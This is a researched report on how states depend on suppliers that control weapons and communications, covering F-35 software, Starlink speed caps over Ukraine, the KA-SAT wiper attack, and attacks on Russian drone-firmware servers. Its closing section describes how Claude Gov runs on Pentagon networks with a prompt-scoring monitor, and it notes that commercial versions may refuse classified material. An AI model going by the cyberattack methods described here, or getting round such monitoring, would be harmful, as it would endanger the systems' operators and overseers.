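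Justin Bronk, an air-power specialist at RUSI, thought the argument was about the wrong dependency. European air forces also rely on the United States for targeting, surveillance, munitions and long-range communications. If they would have none of these without American help, he wrote, mission data "isn't your main problem". He is right that replacing the F-35 alone would not make a country independent. But a force can keep its aircraft while it adds satellites or buys missiles elsewhere over several years, and it cannot keep an F-35 flying without the jet's own supply chain.

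Greg Bagwell, a former Royal Air Force officer, added that the dependence is mutual. The British arms company BAE Systems earned 42 percent of its revenue in the United States in 2023 and 26 percent in Britain. Such ties give many businesses a reason to prevent a break in relations. They offer less protection once a crisis has begun, because a company's losses build up over years, while an air force can run short of parts within weeks.

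### Ukraine's F-16s

According to press reports in early March 2025, the American halt to aid for Ukraine included support for the electronic-warfare equipment on its F-16s, an older American fighter. This equipment jams enemy radars and, like the F-35, needs updated files as those radars change.

The jets kept flying, and their jammers could still use the last files loaded. The reported harm was a gradual loss of protection as Russia changed its radars. The wider suspension of aid and intelligence lasted about a week, until the United States lifted it on 11 March after talks with Ukraine in Saudi Arabia. The files may not have become very outdated in that time. Public accounts do not establish exactly when the jammer updates resumed, or whether Ukraine lost an aircraft because it lacked them.

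Wolfgang Ischinger, a former head of the Munich Security Conference, told the newspaper Bild that Germany might consider cancelling its F-35 contract if the United States restricted German jets as it had restricted Ukraine's F-16s.

### Could an owner "jailbreak" the jet?

In February 2026 Gijs Tuinman, the Dutch State Secretary for Defence, said in a podcast that an owner who still wanted upgrades after a break with Washington could "jailbreak an F-35 just like an iPhone". He added that he should never say such a thing. Jailbreaking a phone means bypassing the maker's restrictions so that it accepts other people's software. On a fighter, this would normally mean defeating its code-signing checks.

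Trevithick (2026) noted in *F-35 Software Could Be Jailbreaked Like An iPhone* that Tuinman did not explain how anyone would jailbreak the jet and may have been speaking figuratively. Even if the jet could be made to accept new software, the Netherlands would have to write it. Lockheed Martin's 13 attempts at one version show how hard that is for a company with the original code and a fleet of test aircraft. The Netherlands would also need its own mission data, a laboratory to check the data in, and a continued supply of parts. The United States could refuse to send those parts as soon as it learned of the jailbreak, and Lockheed Martin might sue.

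There is a security objection too. If Dutch technicians could bypass the jet's protections, a capable enemy might find the same way in.

Tuinman also argued, more convincingly, that the F-35 would remain better than other fighters even without software updates. This could well hold for the first weeks of a war, because the aircraft would keep its stealthy shape and sensors after a break with the supplier. The argument becomes weaker as mission data age and parts run short.

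### What Israel obtained

Israel is the only known operator with an agreement to run its F-35s outside ALIS and ODIN. It is also allowed to install its own software and do the most demanding level of maintenance in Israel. It has its own version of the jet, the F-35I, and a dedicated aircraft for testing changes.

Israel's independence has limits. It still needs parts from abroad, and the United States lists it among the countries that pay for the Partner Support Complex at Eglin. The F-35 Joint Program Office also plans to hire Lockheed Martin to support Israel's ODIN upgrades and maintain its private ALIS server from fiscal 2027. Israel appears to have secured the right to work without the American network while continuing to use parts of it, which gives it a fallback if support stops.

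Britain sought a smaller concession than Israel's and did not get it. According to Sweetman, whom TWZ quotes, it asked for its own mission data laboratory and renewed the request in 2006. The United States finally refused in 2009, judging that its partners were already committed and would trust it to act in good faith. If that account is right, close alliance and early investment did not help Britain much, and its commitment to the programme weakened its position. A buyer would do better to make independence a condition of the purchase. It would also need engineers, depots and test aircraft, which Israel had, to use that independence.

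### Canada's unfinished decision

Canada still has some of the bargaining power that Britain had lost. It agreed in January 2023 to buy 88 F-35s, but Prime Minister Mark Carney ordered a review after President Trump's threats over trade and annexation. Trump also mused in 2025 about selling allies jets with reduced capabilities. Buckby (2026) reported in *Canada Signed an Agreement to Buy 88 Lockheed Martin F-35A Fighter Jets* that by October 2026 Canada had committed to only 16 jets and had set no deadline for deciding on the other 72. The review had been due to end a year earlier.

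One option for Canada is a mixed fleet that includes the Gripen, a fighter made by the Swedish company Saab. Saab is offering to have the Gripen E's engines overhauled in Ontario, but the engines are an American design, so Canada would still depend partly on US approval.

Canada may be using its F-35 review to bargain over trade rather than control of its jets. Defence Minister David McGuinty acknowledged in August that the review was being discussed in trade talks with Washington (Trinh, 2026, *F-35 review part of ‘extremely complex’ negotiation as trade talks continues*). Portugal also questioned the F-35 in March 2025, but it had not committed to a new fighter. The Netherlands already flies the jet, and Tuinman continued to support it even while talking about jailbreaks.

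Canada's air force accepted its first two F-35s in Arizona in October 2026 (The Canadian Press, *Canada receives its first F-35 jets from U.S*, 2026). McGuinty said on 29 October that the full purchase was still under review (The Canadian Press, *Canada still reviewing F-35 purchase*, 2026). Even if Canada buys only 16 jets, it will need mission data from Eglin for as long as it flies them, unless it negotiates other terms.

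## Starlink and Starshield over Ukraine: limits set from outside

A country cut off from American support would probably lose the use of its F-35s over weeks or months, but Ukrainian drone crews lost much of what they needed in a single night in October 2026, when their satellite links began to drop whenever a drone flew fast. The links ran through Starshield, the more heavily encrypted military version of Starlink, which is the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's company SpaceX. The Insider, an independent Russian news outlet, reports that Starlink is the Ukrainian army's main tool for communication and command, and that the country has about 200,000 terminals. Only a few thousand of them connect to Starshield, but many of Ukraine's fastest drones depend on those.

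### How a provider can limit a terminal

A terminal is a flat antenna, small enough to fit on a large drone, that exchanges data with satellites about 550 kilometres up. Each satellite crosses the sky in a few minutes, so the terminal must keep switching to the next one. To do this it needs its own position, which it gets from satellite navigation. It also identifies itself to SpaceX's network with a unique number and a secret key. SpaceX's computers then look up the account and determine what service to allow.

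The provider can therefore refuse service to any terminal inside a closed area. It can also calculate a terminal's speed from successive positions and drop the link above a set limit. It can serve only terminals on an approved list, or give some of them extra privileges. Ukrainian specialists describe Starshield as a "military package" for Starlink terminals, so a terminal that lost the package would presumably fall under the civilian rules.

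All of this happens on the provider's side, so a drone unit has no file to test or refuse, whereas a destroyer's crew can postpone an Aegis update. The unit might learn from an error message that its terminal is moving too fast, but not who set the limit or why.

The first limits were geographic. SpaceX does not offer Starlink inside Russia, and its coverage near Russian-occupied Crimea caused a long dispute. In September 2022, Ukrainian naval drones heading for the Russian fleet there lost their connection. Walter Isaacson originally wrote in his 2023 biography of Musk that Musk had ordered the coverage switched off. Musk replied that it had never been on, and that he had refused an urgent Ukrainian request to activate it because he did not want SpaceX to take part in a major escalation. Isaacson corrected his account, but in both versions the head of a private company decided where a US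 ally could use Starlink in an attack.

### Outages in 2025

On 24 July 2025 Starlink failed worldwide for about two and a half hours. SpaceX blamed a failure of the internal software that runs its core network. Robert Brovdi, commander of Ukraine's drone forces, reported that the service was down along the whole front and that units had carried out combat missions without a video feed.

Starlink went down again on 15 September. According to Interfax-Ukraine, Brovdi reported at 07:28 that it had stopped "along the entire front", and at 08:02 that it was gradually returning after a global failure at SpaceX.

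These were common-mode failures, since one fault disabled every unit that shared the network. Their cause was fairly easy to recognise because customers in other countries lost service at the same moment, which made a decision aimed at Ukraine very unlikely. A disruption confined to Ukraine is much harder to interpret.

### Cutting off Russian units

Russian troops also obtained Starlink terminals, which they were not authorised to use. They placed the terminals as close to the front as they could and mounted transmitters on horses to create mobile access points. By January 2026 they were using Starlink to fly attack drones. One such attack hit a moving passenger train and killed six people, according to Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, as reported in Tech Newsday's *Ukraine says Starlink curbs have slowed Russian drone attacks* (2026).

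SpaceX could not block Russian use of Starlink by location alone, because closing the areas where Russian soldiers used it would also have cut off Ukrainians fighting nearby. In late January, at Ukraine's request, it instead limited how fast terminals could move while connected. Terminals that exceeded roughly 90 km/h for two minutes would restart automatically, according to the Particle.news digest *SpaceX Restricts Russian Starlink Access as ISW Links Move to Ukrainian Gains*. A restart breaks the link between a drone and its pilot. By 3 February, Fedorov had reported "real results", and Musk wrote that the steps seemed to have worked.

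A speed limit affects both sides' drones but not stationary terminals, such as those in trenches. In February SpaceX therefore disabled every unregistered terminal in Ukraine and restored only those on an approval list, which the authorities updated daily. Registration was a large task because only about half of the country's terminals had come through official channels. Ukraine could choose which terminals to approve, but it depended on SpaceX to apply the list.

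Russia looked for people who could register terminals on its behalf. According to Particle.news' *Ukraine Tightens Starlink Access, Reports Russian Coercion of POWs’ Families*, Ukraine's office for prisoners of war warned that Russian agents were pressuring or paying prisoners' families to do so, offering up to about 10,000 hryvnias ($230). Even if an approval list confirms that a terminal is registered to a Ukrainian, it can't confirm who has the terminal.

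The cut-off seems to have hurt Russian forces quickly. The Institute for the Study of War, a US think tank, calculated that Ukraine retook about 200 square kilometres in five days that month, mostly near Zaporizhzhia, and linked the gains to poor Russian communications. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Recaptures 400 Sq Km of Territory* later put the total for the whole offensive at about 400 square kilometres. US intelligence also found an immediate effect, particularly on Russia's ability to coordinate reconnaissance, according to Kyiv Post's *US Intelligence Says Ukraine Regained Territory*.

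It is harder to establish how much of Ukraine's territorial gain was due to the cut-off. Russian troops lost access to Telegram, a messaging app they used as an informal command network, at about the same time. President Volodymyr Zelensky also pointed out that operations in the south had begun before the Starlink changes. Some Ukrainian soldiers noticed no difference in the shelling, according to Newser's *Musk's Starlink Cut Leaves Russian Forces Scrambling*. Moscow, which unlike the soldiers had a motive to play down the damage, insisted that its forces were unaffected. The timing and the American assessment support the view that the cut-off made a real contribution to the Ukrainian advance, but not that it accounts for all 400 square kilometres.

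### The October cap

Eight months later, on the night of 13–14 October, Starlink terminals on Ukraine's own drones began failing because of a speed limit. Serhii Beskrestnov, a communications specialist who advises Zelensky, wrote that terminals with the military package now worked only up to 100 miles per hour (about 160 km/h). He added that nobody had warned the armed forces and that the limit had disrupted several missions. The Insider's *SpaceX limits StarShield speeds on Starlink terminals used by Ukrainian drones* (2026) carried his account the same day.

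The speed at which moving terminals dropped out varied between units, from 72 to 161 km/h, according to press reports compiled in *‘We lose Starlink and lose the interceptor’* (Stanciuc, 2026). Ukraine's 7th Rapid Response Corps reported interruptions of 10 to 20 seconds at 110 to 120 km/h, during which a drone would travel about 300 to 670 metres without pilot control. Flying more slowly made the drones harder to launch and easier to shoot down, so the corps cancelled some missions.

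A commander of medium-range strike drones called the cap "comparable to a nuclear strike against us". His unit had been reaching targets behind Russian jamming by using one Starlink-equipped drone to relay signals to others, so losing one satellite link could stop several drones.

The speed cap did more lasting harm to air defence. Ukraine flies small interceptor drones into Russian attack drones, and the newer Russian types have jet engines and cruise at about 400 km/h. An interceptor held to 160 km/h falls four kilometres further behind every minute. To make it fly faster, its pilot would have to give up the link needed to steer it.

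Accounts of the overall damage differ. Andrii Biletskyi, who commands the army corps that led a successful Ukrainian offensive around Lyman in the summer, said the changes had affected military operations only briefly and had hurt civilians more (Cook, 2026, *The real cost of Ukraine's Starshield limits*). Most Ukrainian units use Starlink to talk and send data, which a speed limit on moving terminals barely affects. The strike commander's unit depended on fast drones, so both men may have described their own experience accurately.

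For ten days it was unclear whether the service was working. On 15 October a source in Ukraine's defence ministry said that Starshield was fully operational again, Meduza's *Starlink service for Ukraine’s military fully resumes* (2026) reported. But moving terminals had started working again only at speeds up to 160 km/h, according to h.ua's *White House ordered limits on SpaceX Starshield service for Ukraine, sources say* (2026). Trump later announced that the restrictions were gone, but Ukrainian forces were still reporting disruption on 23 October, according to Euronews' *Starlink restrictions not lifted in Ukraine despite Trump's claims* (2026). Normal speeds returned overnight into 24 October. Yevhenii Khmara, by then Ukraine's defence minister, said that the ministry's monitoring systems showed stable connections above 250 miles per hour (400 km/h), according to CBS News' *Ukraine says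 it regained full use of Starlink*.

### Who ordered it

Musk gave the first explanation on 14 October. He wrote that the US government owned and controlled Starshield, and that any limits were "decided by the US military and ultimately POTUS" (the president).

Reuters then reported, citing two US officials and a Western official, that the order had come from inside the White House. Pentagon leaders had received a message that Ukraine's Starshield service needed to be slowed, according to The Straits Times' *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* (2026). The officials did not identify who had made the decision or who had carried it out, according to Ya Libnan's reprint of the story, *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine* (2026). A senior US official replied that "the President never made such a request", which left open whether someone else in the White House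 had. The White House called the disruption a "technical malfunction".

Two members of Trump's cabinet gave different explanations. On 17 October Secretary of State Marco Rubio denied that the White House had given an order, and said that Ukraine's terminals had no access to the Starshield package at the time. Three days later Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that Washington had neither ordered a limit nor changed Starshield, and that the provider could make such decisions under its terms of service. h.ua's *Обмеження швидкості Starshield порушило роботу українських дронів та зв'язку на фронті* (2026) reports both statements.

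The Wall Street Journal's sources said that Musk had ordered the restrictions and discussed them with Trump afterwards, and some said the two had also spoken beforehand, according to Meduza's *Did Trump know Musk was about to restrict Ukraine’s military Starlink service?* (2026). People familiar with the matter also told CBS News that the decision was Musk's (*Musk chose to restrict Ukraine's access to SpaceX satellite network, sources say*). The Journal then reported that Trump had asked Musk to lift the limits (Sexton, *WSJ*, 2026). Trump maintained that he had not made the decision and that nobody should blame Musk.

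Musk changed his explanation on 24 October, hours after the service recovered. He wrote that Ukraine's military had broken Starlink's terms by using the civilian service for "offensive drone strikes", and that SpaceX had closed this "loophole" the week before. He still insisted that the US government controlled Starshield. The Queenslander's *Musk says he was behind Starlink speed restriction* (2026) reproduced the post. Zoria (2026), in *Full speed returned to Ukraine's satellite links on Saturday morning*, contrasted it with the ten days in which Musk had held Washington responsible.

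Rubio's, Hegseth's and Musk's later statements could be reconciled if some terminals had military privileges without a proper Starshield subscription and SpaceX withdrew those privileges. But Beskrestnov answered that long-standing limits on civilian Starlink already made the offensive use Musk described impossible, as PBS noted. Those limits included the one SpaceX had set in January at Ukraine's request. If SpaceX had permanently closed a loophole, it is also hard to see why Zelensky found both Starlink and Starshield back at their earlier speeds on the day Musk announced the closure.

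The best-supported account is that Musk made the decision and that people in the White House knew about it beforehand or soon afterwards. Sources for two news organisations attributed the decision to him, and he acknowledged restricting at least the civilian service. Reuters' report of a message to the Pentagon fits this account if Musk spoke to the White House first. But all these press accounts rest on anonymous sources, and none establishes whether Trump approved the cap in advance.

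The motive is also unclear. Trump had just announced a deal to buy Russian diesel and was pressing Ukraine to stop attacking Russian oil refineries. Ukraine also reported that American warnings of incoming ballistic missiles had stopped for several days, though the United States denied withholding intelligence. The timing made many Ukrainians suspect political pressure. But Ukraine does not use Starlink for its long-range attacks on refineries, so a cap could only have pressured Ukraine to stop those attacks, not directly prevented them.

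To diagnose the problem, Ukraine drove vehicles with Starshield terminals into other European countries, where they worked normally at speed. Zelensky concluded that the restriction was "a planned operation". The test ruled out broken terminals and a worldwide fault, and showed that the network was operating differently in Ukraine. The threshold was also a round number in miles per hour, which suggests that someone had entered it. But SpaceX already ran rules based on place, speed and identity over Ukraine, and an engineer who applied one of them to the wrong list of terminals would have produced much the same pattern. Measurements from the ground could show that a rule existed, but not whether anyone had meant it to apply to these drones, or on whose instructions.

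Ukraine did not know whom it had to persuade, so it negotiated with SpaceX, the Pentagon and the rest of the US government at once, while Zelensky appealed to Musk publicly. Ukraine's Starshield contract is with the US government, according to The Straits Times' *Ukraine's Starshield contract with US expires next year, diplomat says* (2026). Yet Hegseth referred the matter to SpaceX, and Musk had referred it to the president.

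### The November limits

The full service lasted less than three weeks. On 12 November Zelensky reported significant new disruptions to Starshield that troops had noticed for several days. A Ukrainian official said every Starshield mission was failing by the third day (Katola, 2026, *100% of Starshield missions were failing by day three*). The reported speed threshold was again 161 km/h. By 16 November a speed limit over Russian-occupied territory was in its seventh day, according to h.ua's *Трамп не чув про обмеження Starlink та Starshield в Україні* (2026).

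This time no one acknowledged imposing limits. SpaceX said publicly that "there has been no change" and told Ukraine's defence ministry that any problem was technical. The Pentagon denied that there were restrictions, and Rubio denied that Trump or other officials had asked for any. When a reporter asked Trump about the limits on 16 November, he answered "I haven't heard that", according to EconoTimes' *Trump Says He Has Not Heard of Ukraine’s Reported Starshield Limits*. Zelensky did not believe the technical explanation. Senior Ukrainian officials told the Financial Times that they saw the cap as pressure during peace talks in which the United States was pushing for a deal.

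Two Ukrainian soldiers told Cook in mid-November that limits were still in force. Their testimony and the return of the same threshold make it hard to believe that nothing had changed for Ukrainian users. SpaceX's denial could still be sincere if the October rule had come back by mistake, for example because someone restored an older settings file. A drone pilot would experience such a fault the same way as a deliberate cap.

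The consequences of the speed limit grew with the number of Russian drones. Ukraine's prime minister, Serhii Koretskyi, expected Russia to launch up to 6,500 jet-powered drones in November, twelve times as many as in August. Zelensky blamed the speed limit for successful attacks on electrical substations, and *Starshield restrictions ‘threaten Ukraine’s energy defences’ ahead of winter* (Kullab, 2026) reported the same concern. The rise in Russian attacks would have strained Ukraine's defences even without the limit, so the share of the damage it caused is unknown.

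Senator Thom Tillis, a Republican, announced an inquiry into the Pentagon's part in the October cap and planned to refer it to the department's inspector general. In November, 105 members of a bipartisan group in the House of Representatives called for Ukraine to regain full access, and senators asked for records of how that access had been managed. A log of changes to the network's settings could show who made them and when, which speed tests in Ukraine cannot.

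### What each side could use instead

Kolomychenko (2026), in *How Will the Loss of Starlink and Telegram Impact Russia’s Military?*, described the February measures as a double blow to Russian troops but thought that neither service was irreplaceable. Russia has its own communications satellites, but its main broadband ones orbit about 36,000 kilometres up. A signal takes about a quarter of a second to travel up to such a satellite and back down. The drone's video makes this trip to reach the pilot, and the pilot's command makes it to reach the drone. This delays the drone's response to an obstacle by about half a second, in which it covers some 13 metres at 100 km/h. With a satellite 550 kilometres up, the same two trips take less than a hundredth of a second. The higher satellites are adequate for a headquarters but poorly suited to steering a drone in its final approach.

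Ukraine has better alternatives in orbit, but few of them. The French company Eutelsat runs a network of low-orbit satellites called OneWeb, but its then chief executive told Reuters in April 2025 that the company had fewer than a thousand terminals in Ukraine. Drones can also relay signals to one another by radio, and some short-range drones trail a fibre-optic cable that nobody can jam or switch off from abroad. Others can finish an attack without any link. For air defence, the Institute for the Study of War expected the November limits to put much more strain on fighter jets and shoulder-fired missiles, which Ukraine has in limited numbers.

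The cap began on 14 October, but Cook reported that Ukraine resumed its attacks on Russian oil refineries the next day, after a pause of several days. Ukraine had never been able to count on Starlink deep inside Russia, so it had built the drones for these attacks to work without it. Its medium-range drones came to depend on Starshield, and they helped Ukraine gain the upper hand in several parts of the front during 2026. Ukraine's Starshield contract expires in 2027, and in early November its diplomats were urgently trying to open talks on a new one.

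## Attacks on the update route: Viasat modems and Russian drone firmware

Ukraine's dependence on Starlink began after attackers disabled KA-SAT, a satellite network owned by the American company Viasat. Bateman (2022), in *Russia's Wartime Cyber Operations in Ukraine*, notes that Starlink terminals began arriving four days after the attack. The provider itself apparently imposed the Starshield limits of 2026. The KA-SAT attackers were outsiders, but they did most of their damage by taking over the network provider's own controls. In 2025 other intruders broke into the servers that supplied software for Russian combat drones.

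### How the modems went down

KA-SAT is a satellite that provides broadband to Europe and parts of the Middle East. Each customer has a dish and a modem, and operators on the ground can see which modems are online, change their settings and send them software. Viasat had bought the network from Eutelsat, but Skylogic, an Italian subsidiary of Eutelsat, still ran the ground equipment during a transition period. At the time of the attack the network served 110,000 to 120,000 modems, according to CyberScoop's *Satellite hack on eve of Ukraine war was a coordinated, multi-pronged assault*.

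Viasat gave its own account five weeks later in *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022). The Record's *NSA, Viasat say 2022 hack was two incidents* reported further details that Mark Colaluca, Viasat's head of information security, gave at a conference in 2023. On 23 February 2022 someone tried several times to log in to the virtual private network (VPN) that administrators used to reach a management centre in Turin, and eventually succeeded. The intruders then moved on to servers that showed how many modems were online and, a few hours later, to a server that delivered software to the modems.

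Early the next morning, as Russia's invasion began, the attackers sent commands to large numbers of modems at once. The commands made each modem run AcidRain, a "wiper" program that overwrites a device's memory and then restarts it. A wiped modem no longer had the data it needed to connect. *AcidRain* (Guerrero-Saade and van Amerongen, 2022) was the first published analysis of the program, and Viasat confirmed that the attackers had used this program. From about 04:15 UTC, large numbers of modems across much of Europe kept dropping off the network for some 45 minutes. The attack disabled 40,000 to 45,000 modems, at least a third of the network.

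Meanwhile, a flood of traffic from modems in Ukraine made it hard for other modems to stay connected. Viasat's servers received more than 100,000 requests in five minutes, so modems that lost their connection could not reconnect. When engineers countered the flood, the attackers concentrated on keeping particular terminals offline, though Viasat could not determine exactly which ones.

Gregory Falco, who co-wrote a Johns Hopkins study of the attack, told Valentino, a reporter for *Aerospace America*, that there was "absolutely no empirical evidence" for the flood. He pointed out that a wiped modem cannot send anything. But the attackers could have used some modems for the flood while wiping others, and Colaluca later supplied specific figures. Viasat's version is therefore more likely, although it depends on the company's own records.

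It is still unclear how the attackers obtained a working login. In 2022, Viasat blamed a misconfigured VPN. Colaluca said a year later that the attackers had used neither a default password nor a previously unknown software flaw, and that the company had considered whether an insider was involved.

Governments were more definite about who was responsible. On 10 May 2022 the UK government's *Russia behind cyber-attack with Europe-wide impact an hour before Ukraine invasion* (2022) called it "almost certain" that Russia had carried out the attack, and named the Ukrainian military as the probable main target. The US statement, *Attribution of Russia’s Malicious Cyber Activity Against Ukraine* (Blinken, 2022), said Russia had meant to disrupt Ukrainian command and control. The public technical evidence is more limited. Guerrero-Saade and van Amerongen found similarities between AcidRain and an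 earlier program that US agencies had linked to Russian military intelligence, but did not think they were enough to link the two programs. The attribution depends mostly on unpublished intelligence and on the timing, which would be a remarkable coincidence if anyone else were responsible.

### Wind turbines and replacement modems

The attack affected several thousand customers in Ukraine and most of the active modems there. *Russia downed satellite internet in Ukraine* (Gulf Today, 2022) reports that Ukrainian military and police units used KA-SAT, citing government contracts seen by Reuters. But most of the disabled modems were outside Ukraine.

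The best-documented bystander is Enercon, a German wind turbine manufacturer, which lost remote monitoring of 5,800 turbines in central Europe with a combined capacity of about 11 gigawatts. Enercon said in its first statement, carried by Evwind, that the turbines were still generating in automatic mode. Grid operators could still limit their output through a separate connection. Enercon had lost a way to notice and diagnose faults, so it asked wind farm owners to report them directly.

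Restoring the links took about eight weeks. On 22 March, 677 wind farms were back online and 618 were still cut off, according to Windfair's *ENERCON regains control of more than 50% of captured turbines*. Evwind's *Over 95 per cent of wind turbines back online* reported that Enercon had reconnected over 95 percent of the turbines by 19 April. Technicians had to replace hardware on site, and many wind farms had no backup link in the meantime. Some switched to mobile networks.

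Viasat repaired some modems over the air and had shipped nearly 30,000 replacements by the end of March. It said that a factory reset would restore the wiped modems, but the British government quoted the company as saying that tens of thousands "cannot be repaired". These statements can both be true if a workshop could reload a modem's memory but a customer at home could not. Rob Joyce, then the NSA's director of cybersecurity, said the modems "had to go back to the factory to be swapped out".

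Viasat dealt with most customers through distributors, which slowed the response further. Colaluca said a large wind farm had depended on the service "unbeknownst to us".

### The dispute over military effect

In March 2022 Victor Zhora, a senior Ukrainian cybersecurity official, told reporters that the attack had caused "a really huge loss in communications in the very beginning of war". Many took him to mean military communications. Dmitri Alperovitch, an American cybersecurity expert, later called the attack "perhaps the most strategically impactful cyber operation in wartime history".

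Zhora gave a different account that September in Zero Day's *Viasat Hack "Did Not" Have Huge Impact on Ukrainian Military Communications*. He said the armed forces communicated mainly by landline and kept satellite links as a backup, so losing them had not interrupted coordination between leaders and troops. A person who had worked with the Ukrainian military said it did not own enough Viasat equipment for the attack to do great harm. Kerttunen, Schuck and Hemmelskamp (2023) also judged the attack's military significance to be limited, and wrote that Ukraine restored satellite and internet connectivity within two days.

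Critics of Zhora's account replied that landlines do not reach soldiers at the front. Ukrainian commanders who defended Kyiv described a collapse in communications there. One brigade commander, Colonel Leonid Khoda, said they were "completely paralyzed". But the commanders blamed radio jamming and did not mention Viasat. Bateman thinks it plausible but unconfirmed that the loss of the modems made the effects of the jamming worse, since troops most need a backup when their radios fail. He also points out that Ukraine had reason to present an optimistic picture to its allies, and that a company in Viasat's position might want to play down the damage.

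Bateman's reading fits the testimony best. Headquarters with working landlines could manage without KA-SAT, but a jammed unit that relied on it may have lost its last link. The number of such units is not publicly known, so Alperovitch's claim remains unproven. Zhora acknowledged that Ukraine's landlines would have given little protection if Russian missiles had destroyed them in the first hours.

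### The servers behind Russia's modified drones

Both armies in Ukraine fly small drones made by the Chinese company DJI, which opposes their military use. DJI's firmware limits how high and far the drones can fly and makes them broadcast an identifying signal. In July 2023 a volunteer group called Russian Hackers for the Front released "1001", modified firmware that removes the limits and the signal and lets a drone fly without satellite navigation. Gijs Tuinman later suggested that an F-35's owner might modify its software in a similar way.

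Shakirov's *Hackers Disrupt Russia's Drone Weaponization Network* describes how the group distributed its firmware. The group kept it off the public internet, apparently so that neither civilians nor Ukrainians could get it. It supplied service centres with laptops, known as terminals, which received the latest version from its servers and installed it on drones. By August 2024 more than 400 centres offered the service. The firmware freed Russian units from DJI's restrictions but made them dependent on the volunteers' servers for each new version.

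In July 2025 intruders broke into those servers, displayed a false message on the terminals and switched the servers off. The group told the centres to stop using their terminals, which halted conversions across the network. Neither Shakirov nor The Record's *Cyberattack deals blow to Russian firmware used to repurpose civilian drones* reported any effect on drones already converted.

Shakirov estimated the loss at 500 to 560 conversions a day, based on the group's own totals, which rose from about 200,000 drones in early March 2025 to 250,000 at the end of May. At that rate, a week's stoppage would have delayed 3,500 to 3,900 drones. The totals cannot be verified, and the analyst Sam Bendett had questioned an earlier one. Centres could also use other modified firmware, or catch up once the terminals worked again.

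The length of the stoppage is uncertain too. The Record later reported that the breach had disabled systems "briefly", but gave no date for their return. The developers at first called the risk of altered firmware "extremely low". They then said they had checked the versions installed during the week before the attack and found no changes, but no independent examination has confirmed this.

Nobody claimed responsibility. Shakirov suspected Ukrainian intelligence, partly because Ukraine's military intelligence agency had taken credit for disrupting a similar Russian project in February 2024. Kyiv Post reported the agency's claim that disabling the servers behind Russian drone software had cut off Russian troops' access to their drones. According to Shakirov, the 2024 attack had a smaller effect, preventing users from updating their drone controllers.

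### What code signing could have stopped

Viasat found no tampering with its firmware files and no evidence that the attackers had used its normal process for distributing updates. CyberScoop reported that Thomas Rid, a scholar of cyber conflict, concluded that the attack had needed less preparation than people had assumed. Checking signatures on firmware updates would not have helped, because the attackers apparently never sent an update.

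The Spanish security researcher Ruben Santamarta studied the software of two modems of the affected type, one working and one wiped. On his blog, Reversemode (2022), he reported that a management function could install and run a program on the modem without checking a signature or replacing the firmware. This would explain how the intruders could use an update server, as Colaluca said they did, while bypassing the normal update process. It is also consistent with Viasat's confirmation that a "legitimate management command" ran AcidRain, although the company did not identify the command.

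If the modems had required a valid signature for every program, however it arrived, they would have rejected AcidRain unless the attackers also had the signing key. Viasat could have made the key hard to steal by keeping it on a computer with no connection to the management network.

Requiring signed programs would not have stopped the intruders from misusing ordinary commands. An operator needs commands to restart modems, change their settings and disconnect customers, and these work without new software. The operator can sign commands too, but its servers send them all day, so they need constant access to the signing key. Anyone who controls those servers can therefore get a harmful command signed.

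Falco told Valentino that with "zero trust" checks inside the network, the break-in at the VPN "wouldn't have mattered". That is probably too optimistic, because someone using a real administrator's account can pass many of these checks, though they would have slowed the intruders. Staged rollout, which sends a command to a few devices first, would have limited the damage even if every check had failed.

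In the drone case, public reports do not mention whether the developers signed their firmware. Signatures could not have kept the servers running, but they could have helped the service centres confirm that a file was genuine, unless the intruders had also altered the terminals that checked it.

### One channel to every device

The management network already had a list of the 40,000 modems and a working connection to each, and the modems accepted its commands, so the hackers did not have to find and break into them one by one. A Viasat official told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the hackers had used "the normal function of the management plane", the part of the network that controls the terminals. The satellite was never attacked, and *Rethinking Satellite Cybersecurity* (2023) classifies the incident as an attack on ground systems.

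Attackers also gain by taking away the operator's means of repair. Viasat would normally have fixed faulty modems through the connection that the wiper had cut. The attackers disabled the modems less than a day after their first login attempts, but delivering replacements by road and post took weeks.

Outsourcing made this channel harder to protect. The VPN belonged to Skylogic's part of the operation, and Falco said that satellite companies often cannot tell whether their contractors follow the agreed security terms. Santamarta argued that nobody should be able to compromise a whole network from one point of access. Viasat did have some internal barriers. The damage stayed within one consumer section of KA-SAT, and the government and aviation customers that Viasat managed directly kept their service. These barriers did not protect Ukrainian units that used the consumer section.

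Both groups of intruders chose effects that their victims noticed at once. With the same access, the KA-SAT attackers might have installed a program that left the modems working and activated later, at a more useful moment. The Russian developers had to consider a similar possibility after their own breach. They believed the firmware was intact, but they shut down their terminals because they could no longer be sure who controlled the channel.

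## Claude on the Pentagon's classified networks

Outsiders carried out the KA-SAT and drone-firmware attacks, but the Pentagon has also treated one of its own suppliers as a possible threat. In March 2026 it shut out the American AI company Anthropic, arguing that the company might tamper with the software it delivered. The government did not claim to have found any tampering. Anthropic makes Claude, a large language model. Such programs are trained on vast amounts of text and can answer questions, analyse documents and, if connected to other tools, carry out tasks with little supervision. The lawsuits that followed put an unusual amount of detail on record about how such a model runs on classified networks.

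### How a model reaches a classified network

US defence and intelligence agencies started using Claude in 2024. Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a set of versions for national-security customers. According to its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), Anthropic trains Claude Gov to handle classified material because the commercial versions may refuse to work with it.

Anthropic trains Claude Gov and hands it to the Pentagon or one of the Pentagon's main contractors. The model then runs on platforms that belong to Anthropic's partners, and Anthropic does not run it for the Pentagon. The fullest description of this arrangement is in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which relies on sworn company statements that the government did not dispute.

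Before anyone can use the model in operations, the Pentagon and outside cloud companies check its security and evaluate its answers. Testers give it prompts that resemble real work, then compare its answers with those of other models and of people. Anthropic responds to their feedback but does not run or supervise the tests.

The approved model does not change with use. Anthropic cannot see officials' prompts, and it cannot open, alter or shut down the model. Claude Gov includes a monitoring program that gives each prompt a risk score, but the company cannot read the scores and the program cannot block an answer. Anthropic cannot patch a model that is already in place, so it trains a complete replacement, which goes through the same tests. The Pentagon decides when to install it.

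Claude on a classified network is more like an F-35's mission data file than a Starlink terminal. It keeps working if Anthropic breaks off relations with the Pentagon, but it gradually falls behind newer models.

### The 30-day deadline

On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy that puts time pressure on the testing stage. It directs the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office to ensure that vendors can deploy their latest models within 30 days of public release, according to Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD's AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026). Hegseth made this "a primary procurement criterion for future model acquisition".

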